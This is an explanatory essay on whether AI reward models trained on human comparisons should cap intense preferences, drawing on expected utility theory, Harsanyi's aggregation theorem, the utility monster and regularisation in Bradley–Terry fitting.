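# Whether learned preference models should cap the influence of intense or extreme preferences

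## What preference intensity is, and what it means to cap it

Preference intensity is how much more a person wants one outcome than another, as distinct from which one they want. Economists and moral philosophers have long argued over whether anyone can measure it. The question now matters in practice for artificial intelligence, because developers train AI systems on the preferences of people who disagree, and some of those people care far more than others, or seem to. A system that simply adds up everyone's preferences can satisfy one person's extreme wish and leave everyone else worse off. A cap is any rule that limits how much a strong preference can count. Whether learned systems should have one depends a good deal on where their estimates of intensity come from.

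### How an AI system learns scores from comparisons

A preference model gives each option a score and is fitted to human choices or ratings. Developers call a preference model a reward model when they use its scores to train an AI system. The best-known use is in language models, the systems behind chatbots. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) divides the usual training into three stages. Developers first tune a language model on good answers that people have written. Then they ask people, called annotators, which of two answers to the same question is better, and fit a reward model to the replies. Last, they adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring answers. The second stage exists because most people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

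In one comparison from their survey, models were asked who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, since political positions change. The annotator preferred the second answer. In this form, the comparison records which answer the annotator preferred, but not how strongly.

Fitting turns many such verdicts into scores. Developers typically take a language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the model until its numbers predict the annotators' choices as well as possible. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of choosing one answer over another is a logistic (S-shaped) function of the difference in their scores. Liu and colleagues point out that because only the difference matters, adding the same constant to every score doesn't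 change the fit. Scores are therefore meaningful only relative to each other, as when one answer leads another by 2.

The last stage of training makes heavy use of those leads. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write out the standard objective: raise the expected score, minus a penalty for drifting away from the original model. In the idealised case this has an exact solution,

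$$\pi^{*}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$ is the original probability of answer $y$, $r(y)$ is its score, and $\beta$ sets how hard the training pushes. Take two answers that start out equally likely, one of which leads by 2. With $\beta = 1$ the better-scored answer becomes about 7 times as likely as the other; with $\beta = 3$, about 400 times. So a mere ranking of answers would not be enough to train on. The distance between scores governs how far the system's behaviour moves, and every annotator's opinion has to pass through that one set of distances. Halpern and colleagues conclude that where annotators really disagree, fitting a reward model is already a way of combining preferences, even if its designers think of it as statistics.

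### Measuring intensity with lotteries

Learned scores describe how a pool of annotators chooses between definite answers. The older theory of intensity starts with one person's choices between lotteries. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes, each with a stated probability.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the method with a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Her ranking doesn't show whether she likes Bangkok nearly as much as Cardiff or barely more than Amsterdam. To find out, we can offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the odds until she is indifferent. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok scores 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

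Those three numbers form a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes so that a person's choices, including choices between lotteries, maximise the expected number. For a lottery $L$ that yields outcome $x_k$ with probability $p_k$, the expected number is

$$EU(L) = \sum_k p_k\, u(x_k).$$

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that such a function exists exactly when a person's preferences meet four conditions. She can compare any two lotteries, and her preferences are never circular. For any three outcomes she ranks from best to worst, some lottery between the best and the worst is as good to her as the middle one. If she prefers one lottery to another, mixing the same third lottery into both, in the same proportion, doesn't change her preference.

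People often break the last condition. In a famous example from the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a sure 2,400 dollars to a draw from 100 tickets, of which 33 pay 2,500 dollars, 66 pay 2,400 and one pays nothing. If those 66 tickets instead pay nothing under both options, many of the same people switch, preferring a 33 in 100 chance of 2,500 dollars to a 34 in 100 chance of 2,400. No utility function fits both choices, so anyone who infers a utility function from actual behaviour is approximating.

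Even for a consistent person, utility numbers are partly arbitrary. The traveller's 0, 0.75 and 1 could just as well be 1, 4 and 5, which come from multiplying by 4 and adding 1. Suppose she can choose between Bangkok for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of Cardiff and a 20% chance of Amsterdam. The gamble has the higher expected utility on both scales, with 0.8 against 0.75 on the old one and 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2 against 4 on the new one. Every other choice also stays the same, because multiplying all utilities by a positive constant and adding another constant changes every expected utility in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) compares this to temperature, which Celsius and Fahrenheit express in different numbers. Changing the scale preserves the ratios between gaps in utility. The LessWrong entry *utility function*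 reduces an agent's numbers for ice cream to the statement that the step from vanilla to chocolate is 60% as large as the step from no ice cream to vanilla.

The choice of scale doesn't matter when describing one person's preferences, but it becomes a problem when comparing two people's. Suppose a second traveller makes all the same choices as the first, at the same odds. She may love Cardiff, while the first traveller may only dislike it less than the other options. Both have utilities of 0, 0.75 and 1, which could equally be written as 0, 75 and 100, and no further choices between lotteries will show which of them cares more about Cardiff. Comparing the strength of their preferences requires an assumption from outside their choices.

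### Ten people and two policies

Suppose ten people face two policies, A and B. Nine of them each gain 1 from A and nothing from B. The tenth gains 20 from B and nothing from A. Assume that a gain of 1 is the same amount for everyone. B has the higher total, 20 to 9. If we cap each person's contribution at 5, A wins 9 to 5.

The result depends on that assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out what different assumptions permit. If each person's scale can be stretched separately without loss of information, then rewriting the tenth person's 20 as 2 leaves her preferences unchanged but switches the decision to A. The sum is then meaningless, because utilities can be added only if everyone's are measured in the same unit. People have tried to stipulate a common unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) mentions the utilitarians'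 fictional "utile" and the money used in cost–benefit analysis, and adds that people often disagree about how to convert into either.

A cap needs a baseline as well as a shared unit. A plain sum needs only the unit, because moving one person's zero point adds the same amount to both totals. Suppose we write the tenth person's utilities as −20 under A and 0 under B, instead of 0 and 20. Her gain from B is still 20, but an upper limit of 5 on her utility no longer has any effect, so A totals 9 − 20 = −11, B totals 0, and B wins. The example sets its baseline by stipulation, measuring each gain from what the person would have under the other policy. A system that learns from real people also needs a way to set its baseline.

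The level of the cap matters as much. With nine people on the other side, A wins if the cap is below 9, and B wins if it is above 9. A cap of 5 still lets the tenth person outvote four others. Whether she should lose to nine is a separate question, and the answer may well depend on whether her 20 represents relief from severe pain or a whim. A well-known theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports using the plain sum. A well-known objection to it is the "utility monster", an imagined creature whose gains are far larger than everyone else's.

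### Four kinds of extreme preference

The tenth person's 20 could come from quite different sorts of preference, and they call for different treatment.

| Kind | Utilities | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| A large scale | 0, 15, 20, where another person has 0, 0.75, 1 | Same choices between lotteries, 20 times the weight in a sum |
| A one-outcome preference | 0, 0, 1 | A 1% chance of the last outcome beats the middle one for certain (0.01 against 0) |
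| A taste for risk | 0 for £0, 25 for £50, 100 for £100 | A 30% chance of £100 beats £50 for certain (30 against 25) |
| No upper limit | 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on without end | For any sure prize there is a bigger one worth chasing at any odds, however poor |

A person with a large scale treats odds exactly as her neighbour does, so she need not be reckless. She is extreme only in comparison with her neighbour. The other three rows describe gamble-like preferences, which lead a person to accept poor odds, or almost any odds, for a chance at something she values highly. A one-outcome preference can be gamble-like even on a tiny scale, because values of 0, 0 and 0.001 would lead to the same choices as 0, 0 and 1.

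The taste for risk is the hardest to interpret. Perhaps the second £50 is worth three times the first to this person because she needs £100 for a deposit. Or perhaps the two are worth the same to her and she enjoys a gamble. The lottery method gives 0, 25 and 100 either way. Quiggin (2002) recalls in *Expected utility* that some founders of the theory firmly refused to interpret the numbers any further. Leonard Savage warned against confusing utilities from lotteries with the "almost obsolete" notion of utility without risk, and Kenneth Arrow called measurable utility under certainty "a meaningless concept". Allais disagreed, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and held that utility corresponds to something real in the person, such as strength of desire. The dispute matters for caps because, if lottery-based utility mixes desire with a taste for risk, a cap will sometimes limit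 the influence of a strong need rather than a liking for gambles, and we can't tell which from the utilities alone.

Having no upper limit is also different from valuing something infinitely, because every outcome can have a finite utility while the list of utilities goes on rising. The standard illustration is the St Petersburg game, which Nicolas Bernoulli described in 1713. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and if that takes $n$ tosses, the player receives a prize of utility $2^n$. The chance of needing exactly $n$ tosses is $1/2^n$, so each possible length of game adds $2^n \times 1/2^n = 1$ to the expected utility, and the total is infinite. The player should then give up any sure prize for one round. If the prizes are in money, the paradox goes away once extra money matters less and less to the player. That solution doesn't work when the prizes are stated in utility.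 One reply, defended by the philosopher Vann McGee, is that utility functions ought to have an upper limit.

### Where a cap can act

Between a person's wish and a system's behaviour, a limit can come in at five places.

1. Reading intensity from choices. Developers have to turn what people do into an estimate of how much they care, and they can hold the large estimates down. A plain vote is the limiting case: the ten people cast nine votes for A and one for B, and the 20 never appears. There is some reason for caution at this stage, since behaviour can mislead. The Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* describes a smart pantry that observes someone eating Doritos whenever they are there and infers a preference, where habit and availability may explain it better.

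2. Fitting the model. One score per answer has to serve all annotators at once. Halpern and colleagues find that the usual method favours answers with broad acceptance over answers that fewer people support strongly, so a limit of sorts can arise here without anybody having written one.

3. Rescaling. Developers can multiply each person's whole utility function by a constant so that everyone's is equally large by some measure. If the gap between best and worst becomes 1 for all ten people, A wins by 9 to 1, and nobody's ranking of lotteries changes. The measure is open to argument: *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* makes the case for equal variance, on the ground that this most plausibly gives each person an equal say.

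4. Clipping. Here the limit replaces any utility beyond it, so that the tenth person's 20 becomes 5. Unlike rescaling, this can change what she appears to choose. Suppose that a third policy would give her 5 for certain. On her own numbers she would rather have an even chance of B (worth 10), with nothing otherwise. After clipping, that gamble is worth 2.5 and loses to the sure 5.

5. Limiting each person's effect on the result. This leaves the utilities alone and restricts how far one participant can move the decision. Say that ten people each name a number for how cautious a chatbot should be; nine name 1 and one names 20. The average is 2.9 and the median is 1. If the tenth person names 2,000 instead, the average jumps to 200.9 and the median stays where it was. When each person has one favourite point and likes others less the further they lie from it, median voting also leaves nobody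 with a reason to misreport, a result that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Hervé Moulin.

A developer cannot freely swap one of these for another. Dividing by 20 fully corrects a large scale, but 0, 0, 1 remains a one-outcome preference however it is rescaled. None of the last three can restore an intensity that the reading or the fitting has already lost.

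## Reasons to count intensity and reasons to limit it

A plain majority vote ignores intensity, which is clearly intolerable in some cases. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) presents one such case from the economist David Pearce. Four of the five children in a kindergarten can have 1,001 toys each instead of 1,000, but if they do, the fifth child dies of an illness that the other option would cure. The extra toys win the vote four to one. Anyone appalled by this already believes that a group's decision should depend on how much each person has at stake, as well as on how many people are on each side.

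The case for counting intensity in full is that people usually want something badly because they would be badly off without it. For example, a few users of a college-advice chatbot may desperately need to hear about Pell Grants, the US government's grants for low-income students, while the rest have no use for them. If strong preferences mostly reflect needs like these, a system that discounts them will mostly harm people with a lot to lose.

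The argument for counting intensity is weakest in its claim that intensity "mostly" tracks need. In the kindergarten example, we know that the fifth child's preference is so strong because the child could die, and that prospect settles the matter. If we had only the numbers, 20 for that child and 1 for each of the others, we would want to know what the 20 stood for. Someone who favours caps can therefore agree that the child must live and still say that need, rather than intensity, explains why. A learned system that counts intensity would be using it as a proxy for need, so the argument holds only to the extent that the two match.

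### Harsanyi's theorem

John Harsanyi's argument for adding up utilities makes no appeal to need. He proved in 1955 that three premises are enough. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states them roughly as follows:

1. Each person's ranking of lotteries meets the conditions of expected utility theory.
2. The group's ranking of lotteries meets the same conditions.
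3. The group respects unanimity over lotteries. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everybody, it is at least as good for the group. If it is also better for somebody, it is better for the group.

It follows that the group must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities,

$$W(x) = \sum_{i} w_i\, u_i(x),$$

where $u_i$ is the utility function of person $i$, and her weight $w_i$ is positive and stays the same whatever the outcome.

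If two lotteries give every person the same expected utility, everyone is indifferent between them, and by unanimity so is the group. The group's score for a lottery can therefore depend only on the individuals' expected utilities. In a coin toss between two outcomes, each person's expected utility lies halfway between her utilities for the outcomes. The group's score also lies halfway between its scores for the two outcomes, because the group maximises expected utility too. At other odds, both are weighted averages with the same weights. This is possible only if the group's score is a linear function of individual utilities, so an extra unit of utility for one person must add the same amount to the score wherever she starts from. The step from 5 to 20 must therefore count at the same rate per unit as the step from 0 to 5, whereas a cap would count it at a lower rate.

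Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, report that AI researchers use this theorem to argue that AI systems should maximise people's combined preferences. They add that the theorem also requires everyone to agree on how likely each outcome is. *The Sign Estimator* (2025), a paper on training language models for users who disagree, similarly appeals to "widely accepted axioms" and concludes that a reward model should add up its users' utilities.

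But Harsanyi's theorem supports this argument less than it seems to, because it doesn't fix the weights. The tenth person's gain of 20 can count as 20 in the sum, or as 1 if her weight is 1/20, and the group meets all three premises either way. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) notes that the theory starts from choices, which provide no information about intensity. So the theorem rules out transforming a person's utilities nonlinearly, but it doesn't determine how large they should be relative to anyone else's.

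In a separate argument for equal weights, Harsanyi asked what a rational person would choose for society if she had an equal chance of being anyone in it. He concluded that she would maximise average utility. John Rawls, starting from a similar thought experiment, concluded that she would look after whoever was worst off. Harsanyi's version requires her to compare being one person with being another, so she needs the shared unit that choices between lotteries don't provide.

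### The premise that a cap gives up

Because the weights are open, rescaling is compatible with all three premises. Dividing the tenth person's utilities by 20, for example, is a choice of weight. A limit that transforms utilities nonlinearly violates one of the premises, and which one depends on when the limit is applied.

Suppose a system clips each person's utility for every outcome and then picks the lottery with the highest expected total. It maximises expected utility, so it gives up unanimity over lotteries, meaning it will sometimes go against a preference that somebody holds and nobody opposes.

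Suppose instead that the system calculates each person's expected utility for the lottery and then shrinks the large values, for instance by taking square roots. It still respects unanimity, because making anyone better off raises the total. However, the group no longer maximises expected utility. Take two patients and one dose of medicine, which gives a utility of 1 to whoever gets it. Giving it to either patient scores √1 + √0 = 1. Tossing a coin for it gives each patient an expected utility of 0.5 and scores √0.5 + √0.5, or about 1.41. The group now prefers the toss to either of its possible results, which no expected utility maximiser would do.

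Many people think that the group is right. The economist Peter Diamond raised this kind of case against Harsanyi in 1967, arguing that the toss gives both patients a fair chance. Harsanyi replied that when we act for other people we should follow "higher standards of rationality" than in our own affairs. Amartya Sen agreed, but doubted that those standards included the condition on mixing lotteries, which the coin toss breaks. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) sides with Sen because Harsanyi's framework requires society to take exactly the same attitude to risk as its members, while the paper holds that someone who acts for society ought to be more careful than she would be for herself. Shrinking large utilities is one way of being more careful, since it makes the group turn down long shots that its members would accept.

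Critics have also challenged unanimity. Two business partners may both want to risk the firm on a lawsuit, one because she expects to win and the other because he expects to lose and would be glad to see the firm close. They agree, but at least one of them has the odds wrong. Greaves cites Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont for the view that people deserve deference about their tastes but not about matters of fact. This is a good reason to allow exceptions to unanimity, but it doesn't yet justify a cap, because correcting the partners' beliefs would address the problem more directly.

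The remaining premise is that individuals satisfy the conditions of expected utility theory. Real people do violate these conditions, as in Allais's example. But it would be odd for a defender of caps to reject the premise, because without it there are no utilities to cap.

*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that a group that violates unanimity only slightly still stays close to a weighted sum of individual utilities. This is a problem for caps, because if a group maximises expected utility and its cap moves it far from every weighted sum, it must sometimes depart substantially from unanimous preferences. A cap that causes only tiny departures from unanimity therefore has very little effect.

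### The utility monster

The best-known reason for a limit comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. In 1974 he imagined beings who gain enormously more from any sacrifice than the people making it lose. If the right policy is the one with the highest total utility, everyone should give up everything to such a being. Nozick thought this was absurd and concluded that the right policy can't simply be the one with the highest total.

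Barta (2024), in *A Bestiary of Utility Monsters*, defines the original monster as someone who always gains more from the next unit of a good than anyone else would. If an ordinary person gains 1 from her first unit, 1/2 from her second, 1/3 from her third and so on, a monster that gains 2 from every unit receives all of them. Barta also describes milder versions. A monster that gains 0.4 from every unit would receive nothing until everyone else had two units, and would then receive the rest. Neither monster's gains ever shrink. A single large gain is different, and Barta sees nothing wrong with treating a dying patient before someone with a minor injury.

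An upper limit on utility stops the first monster. If each unit is worth 2 to the monster and nobody's total can count for more than 10, the monster gets five units and the sixth goes to someone else. But the same limit applies to a patient who needs six doses of a drug, each of which relieves pain worth 2, so her sixth dose also counts for nothing. To tell her apart from the monster, a system would have to take into account that her need ends at six doses, which a cap on the total doesn't do.

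Derek Parfit doubted that we can learn anything from the utility monster. Its life would have to be millions of times better than the best human life, and he thought we couldn't imagine such a life even dimly, which makes our reaction to it hard to trust. Barta answers that a moral theory has to cope with possible beings as well as actual ones, and that people may one day be able to build an artificial monster. Parfit's reply is even less reassuring for a system that learns from data. The same problem arises if the system assigns someone a very large utility, which could happen through an estimation error even if nobody's life is that good.

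We could also avoid the utility monster by denying that utilities can be compared between people, but this would remove the basis for the dying child's claim too. Barta objects that practical decisions often force us to act as though we could make such comparisons.

The LessWrong essay *Humans are utility monsters* argues that most people already accept a utility monster, namely themselves. When a government plans a hydroelectric dam, nobody adds up the losses to all the squirrels in the valley. More usefully for this report, one reader commented that the monster's enormous utility is a fact about the monster, and asked why it should determine how much weight anyone else gives it. Harsanyi's theorem leaves room for this question because it doesn't fix the weights. If the first monster's weight were 1/100, its gain per unit would count as 0.02, and every ordinary person would receive 49 units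 before it got any. A low weight delays when the monster starts to receive units, which may be enough when there is a limited amount to share out, but the monster's gains still never shrink.

### An equal say

The monster is offensive partly because one party's wishes decide everything. A natural remedy is the principle that everyone affected by a decision is owed an equal say in it. Hardly anybody rejects this principle, but people mean two different things by it. Utilitarians mean that a gain of a given size counts the same whoever receives it, so with the ten people and two policies, B wins by 20 to 9. Others mean equal influence, where each person's preferences, taken as a whole, carry the same weight, so A wins by 9 to 1.

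The argument for equal influence starts from the premise that a person's choices between lotteries fix her utilities except for their scale. On this view, a fair procedure should respond to what people prefer and ignore who they are, so it has no legitimate basis for giving one person a larger scale than another.

Peitler and Schlag prove a version of this. They keep Harsanyi's premises and add anonymity, so the group's ranking stays the same if people swap preferences with one another. To restrict the information the group uses, they start from two conditions they find in Kenneth Arrow's work. The first is that the group ignores preferences about options that aren't on offer, and the second is that removing an option never changes how the group ranks the rest. No rule meets all these conditions, but relaxing either of Arrow's in a precise way leaves exactly one rule, which scales each person's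 utilities from 0 for their worst option to 1 for their best and adds them up.

Which options count as the worst and the best depends on which condition is relaxed, and in the kindergarten example this changes the outcome. If the scale covers only the two options on offer, an extra toy is worth 1 to each of four children and survival is worth 1 to the fifth. The toys win by four to one, as they did in the vote. If the scale covers everything that could conceivably happen, including each child's own death, an extra toy is worth only a small fraction of it, say 0.001. Four toys then add 0.004 and the fifth child's survival adds nearly 1, so survival wins.

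Giving everyone an equal say need not silence people in desperate situations, provided that everyone's scale is wide enough to include such situations. This condition is hard for a learned system to meet. When an annotator compares two chatbot answers, her choice doesn't reveal how much the difference between them matters to her compared with losing her home. A system that equalises scales over only the answers it has seen can therefore give a mild preference as much weight as a desperate need.

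Developers can limit the influence of intense preferences without settling the arguments for and against doing so. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes a way to combine the views of several stakeholders on transplant policy. The method represents each stakeholder's priorities as a list of weights, scales every list to the same length and takes the average. A stakeholder therefore gains no influence by multiplying all her weights by ten, whether she is exaggerating or really does care ten times as much.

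That last consequence is the main objection to equal influence. It gives the preferences of someone who hardly cares about the result as much weight as those of someone whose life depends on it. It also leaves one-outcome preferences unchanged, so a person who has them puts all their influence on a single outcome.

### Utilities that record a taste for risk

Sen, and later John Weymark, objected to Harsanyi's argument on different grounds. The argument's conclusion is about utilities inferred from lotteries, whereas utilitarians want to add up well-being, and the two need not be the same. For example, the traveller's utilities for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff were 0, 0.75 and 1. Squaring them gives 0, 0.56 and 1, which ranks the cities in the same order. Only the original numbers predict her choices between lotteries, but that doesn't make them the right measure of how good each city would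 be for her.

The difference can be large. Suppose that two people divide 100 units of some good. A cautious man's utility is the square root of his share, with the share written as a fraction, and a gambler's utility is the square of hers. He would take 25 units for certain as readily as an even chance of all 100. She would want about 71. Both utilities run from 0 to 1, so the two already have equal influence in the sense just described. If the gambler's share is $g$, the sum is

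$$\sqrt{1-g} + g^2,$$

and its highest value comes at $g \approx 0.93$.

| Gambler's share | His utility | Her utility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 50 units | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.96 |
| 93 units | 0.26 | 0.86 | 1.13 |
| 100 units | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Maximizing the sum of their utilities gives her 93 of the 100 units and him 7, and it ranks an equal split below giving everything to either of them. Yet they may well enjoy the goods equally. Suppose each person's pleasure equals the square root of their fraction of the goods, and she simply likes risk. Then she gets more because she likes risk, and total pleasure is 1.23, compared with 1.41 under an equal split.

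Clipping reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the limit applies to the same lottery-based scale that caused it. If neither person's utility can count for more than 0.5, the total is highest when the gambler gets between 71 and 75 units.

Adjusting the weights is no better. If the cautious man's weight rises from 1 to 1.2, the best division jumps from one that gives the gambler most of the goods to one that gives her none. No choice of weights makes the equal split come out best, because both people would prefer a draw in which he has a 73% chance of winning all 100 units and she has a 27% chance. His expected utility from the draw is 0.73, against 0.71 from the equal split, and hers is 0.27, against 0.25. Insisting on the equal split therefore overrides the preferences of both people it is meant to treat fairly.

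That may still be the right thing to do, since one of them has nothing after the draw. Greaves notes that people who value equality for its own sake have a principled reason to reject unanimity over lotteries. But the example shows what they give up by rejecting it. Harsanyi replied to Sen in a similar way, arguing that if Sen accepted the premises, he would have to maximise a weighted sum of these utilities anyway, and that refusing to call them welfare would only disguise this.

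Greaves defends Harsanyi in another way. She argues that Sen and Weymark assume well-being is a precise quantity that utilities from lotteries might fail to match, and that there probably is no such quantity. She compares this to asking whether a cubic box twice as big as another needs a doorway twice as wide. The question has no answer until we decide whether "twice as big" refers to side length, face area or volume. Before the 1940s, she suggests, saying that one gain in well-being was twice another had no settled meaning either. Harsanyi settled it by tying the word "well-being" to choices under risk, much as a physicist might settle which of two quantities to call "mass". On this account, he neither made an unjustified assumption nor changed the subject.

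She also looks for rival scales and finds few. One proposal counts the distinguishable steps of happiness between two states. She notes that the same idea is behind the Borda count, the voting rule that scores an option by how many others it beats. Another proposal would use a physical quantity that goes with happiness, if brain science finds one. Neither scale necessarily tracks how much a change matters to the person. For example, there might be many tiny steps between two states that we would call almost equally good. A scale built from lotteries is at least tied to importance, because it is based on what risks would be worth taking for the change.

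If Greaves is right, it makes no sense to ask whether the gambler's utilities measure her "true" well-being, but it still makes sense to ask which lotteries are good for her. This limits how far a developer can rely on the reply, because Greaves starts from rankings of lotteries by how good they are for each person, while an AI system starts from what people choose. If preferring something makes it better for a person, the two match and the gambler's square needs no correction. If her choices partly reflect a thrill that does her no good, the system should correct her utilities before anyone adds them to other people's. A cap is a poor way to do this because it also reduces the weight given to real needs.

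### Preferences as evidence

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the dispute starts from a mistaken premise. They regard the preferences that AI systems collect as evidence about what people value, and they think summing them as utilities mistakes the evidence for the goal. They distinguish three things that developers tend to treat as one: what would make a person's own life go better, what she thinks best all things considered, and what she happened to tell an annotation tool. Suppose a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted stories, and most say yes. Adding up the answers may give a fair estimate of immediate enjoyment, but it is little evidence of whether the chatbot should generate those stories, and the copyright holders might reasonably have a veto.

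They also object to combined preferences as a goal even if a system could estimate them perfectly. Some of a person's options may not be comparable for her, so no single number represents their worth. Comparing different people's preferences requires a moral justification that utility theory can't supply. A single system planning for everyone's combined preferences would face an impossible computing task and give enormous power to whoever built it. They propose that AI systems instead follow standards suited to their roles, which the people affected negotiate and none of them could reasonably reject. Philosophers call this approach contractualism.

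On this view, a cap is a working rule that should be judged by whether it serves those standards in a particular setting, and there is no reason to expect one cap to suit every setting. Sometimes the standards will call for giving some people more influence instead. If most annotators don't notice a certain kind of demeaning content, an average of their ratings will let it through. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people it targets, or even all the weight to the person who objects most strongly, partly because those people often know more about the harm. Capping every annotator's influence on principle would discard that knowledge.

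Intensity still matters under contractualism, because the parties to a negotiation have to decide whose objection is weighty enough to block a proposal. A minor inconvenience shouldn't block a proposal that prevents serious illness. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) develops a version of the approach for systems with limited time and computing power. This version aims for mutual benefit, understood in terms of people's preferences or welfare, so someone still has to compare the benefits.

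*Position* (2026), a paper on aligning AI with people's aspirations, raises a different worry, that a fair negotiation among parties with bad values may endorse those values. It proposes a floor of non-negotiable objectives that takes priority over people's preferences. Such a floor restricts what people can ask for, however strongly they want it. It would block an intense wish to hurt someone, but it would not settle whether the tenth person's 20 should outweigh a small loss for each of nine others.

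## How a learned model infers intensity from choices

In the ten-person example, the tenth person's gain of 20 was given. A learned system has to estimate such numbers from what people do. It can use their comparisons, choices between gambles, ratings or the time they take to decide, but none of these directly measures how much a person cares.

### Consistency stands in for intensity

The Bradley–Terry model turns comparisons into scores. If answers A and B have scores $s_A$ and $s_B$, the probability that an annotator chooses A is

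$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}.$$

Fitting runs this formula backwards. If annotators choose A in a share $p$ of comparisons, the gap that fits is

$$s_A - s_B = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

| Share choosing A | Gap in scores |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 90% | 2.2 |
| 99% | 4.6 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 |
| 100% | infinite |

The model infers the intensity of a preference from how consistently people choose one option over another. This is reasonable up to a point, since people hesitate and contradict themselves more when two options are close. But a mild preference can also be consistent. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) compare removing an obvious spelling error with replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. Nearly everyone would choose the better answer in both cases, so the model assigns both improvements about the same very large gap in score.

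Whitfill and Slocum point out that most datasets contain only one comparison for each pair of answers. The reward model therefore has to generalise from other pairs to estimate what share of people would choose each answer.

Another theorem shows that no training method that uses only comparisons between answers can always find the language model a developer would prefer. Suppose one model does better on a medical question and another does better on a spelling question. A developer who cares mostly about medicine and one who cares mostly about spelling would label the answers identically, so any such method must give both developers the same model, even though they prefer different ones. The theorem covers every possible preference, so it doesn't establish how often comparisons mislead in practice.

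### Penalties on large scores

A model can infer an infinite gap between two scores from very little data. Glickman (2026), in *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players*, gives the example of a player who beats another in all five of their games. Choosing scores that make this record as likely as possible gives her a 100% chance of winning the next game, but five games are too few to justify that conclusion.

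The usual remedy is regularisation, a penalty on large scores. Instead of choosing the scores that make the observed choices most likely, the fitting procedure maximises

$$\ell(s) - \lambda \sum_j s_j^2,$$

where $\ell(s)$ is the logarithm of the probability that the scores give to the observed choices, and $\lambda$ sets how heavy the penalty is. Beyond some point, widening the gap costs more than it gains.

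Glickman describes another method, which adds $\delta$ made-up wins and $\delta$ made-up losses for each option against every other option, where $\delta$ can be a fraction. With $\delta = 1/2$, a single real win implies a 75% chance of winning again. If one answer wins all $n$ comparisons with another, the gap is $\ln((n+\delta)/\delta)$. The table compares this method with a squared penalty of roughly matching strength.

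| Comparisons, all won by the same answer | No penalty | Added results, δ = 1/2 | Squared penalty, λ = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | infinite | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 50 | infinite | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| 500 | infinite | 6.9 | 5.8 |

*Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) derives a similar method by assuming that, before any comparisons are seen, an option's chance of beating an average one is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The fit then works as though each option had been compared with an average one twice, winning once and losing once.

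Regularisation is the first cap in the process, although developers mostly use it for statistical reasons. The limit it sets rises as comparisons accumulate. That suits its statistical purpose, but it can understate needs that rarely come up in the data. Suppose annotators agree unanimously on 5 comparisons about Pell Grants and on 500 about spelling. If regularisation adds half a win and half a loss to each set, the estimated gap between the preferred and rejected answers is 2.4 for the grants and 6.9 for the spelling, even if the grants matter far more to the people who need them. A real reward model shares what it learns across similar questions, so the effect would be less regular, but regularisation still has the most effect where there is the least data.

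Reward models for chatbots also need such a limit. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a common failure in which a reward model's predicted probabilities drift towards 1. To counter this, it penalises widening the gap between two responses' scores, and the penalty grows as the probability approaches 1.

### Strong preferences that nearly cancel

Finite scores can still be fragile. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) studies how a model predicts comparisons that nobody has made. If annotators compare answer A with answer C, and B with C, but never A with B, the model subtracts B's lead over C from A's lead over C and turns the result into a prediction for A against B.

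Suppose 98% of annotators prefer B to C, which gives B a lead of 3.89 over C, and 99% prefer A to C, which gives A a lead of 4.60. A then leads B by 0.70, so the model predicts that 67% of people would choose A over B. Training never reproduces the data exactly, however, and the table shows how this prediction changes if the model learns a slightly different share for A and C.

| Learned share choosing A over C | A's lead over C | A's lead over B | Predicted share choosing A over B |
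|---|---|---|---|
| 98.01% | 3.90 | 0.01 | 50% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.70 | 67% |
| 99.99% | 9.21 | 5.32 | 99.5% |

These shares come from Xu and Kankanhalli's example. They print 96% for the last prediction, but their formula gives 99.5%. An error of one percentage point in either direction moves the model's prediction from about even to nearly certain. If a developer trains a chatbot on these scores with $\beta = 1$, and A and B start out equally likely, A ends up either about as likely as B or about 200 times as likely.

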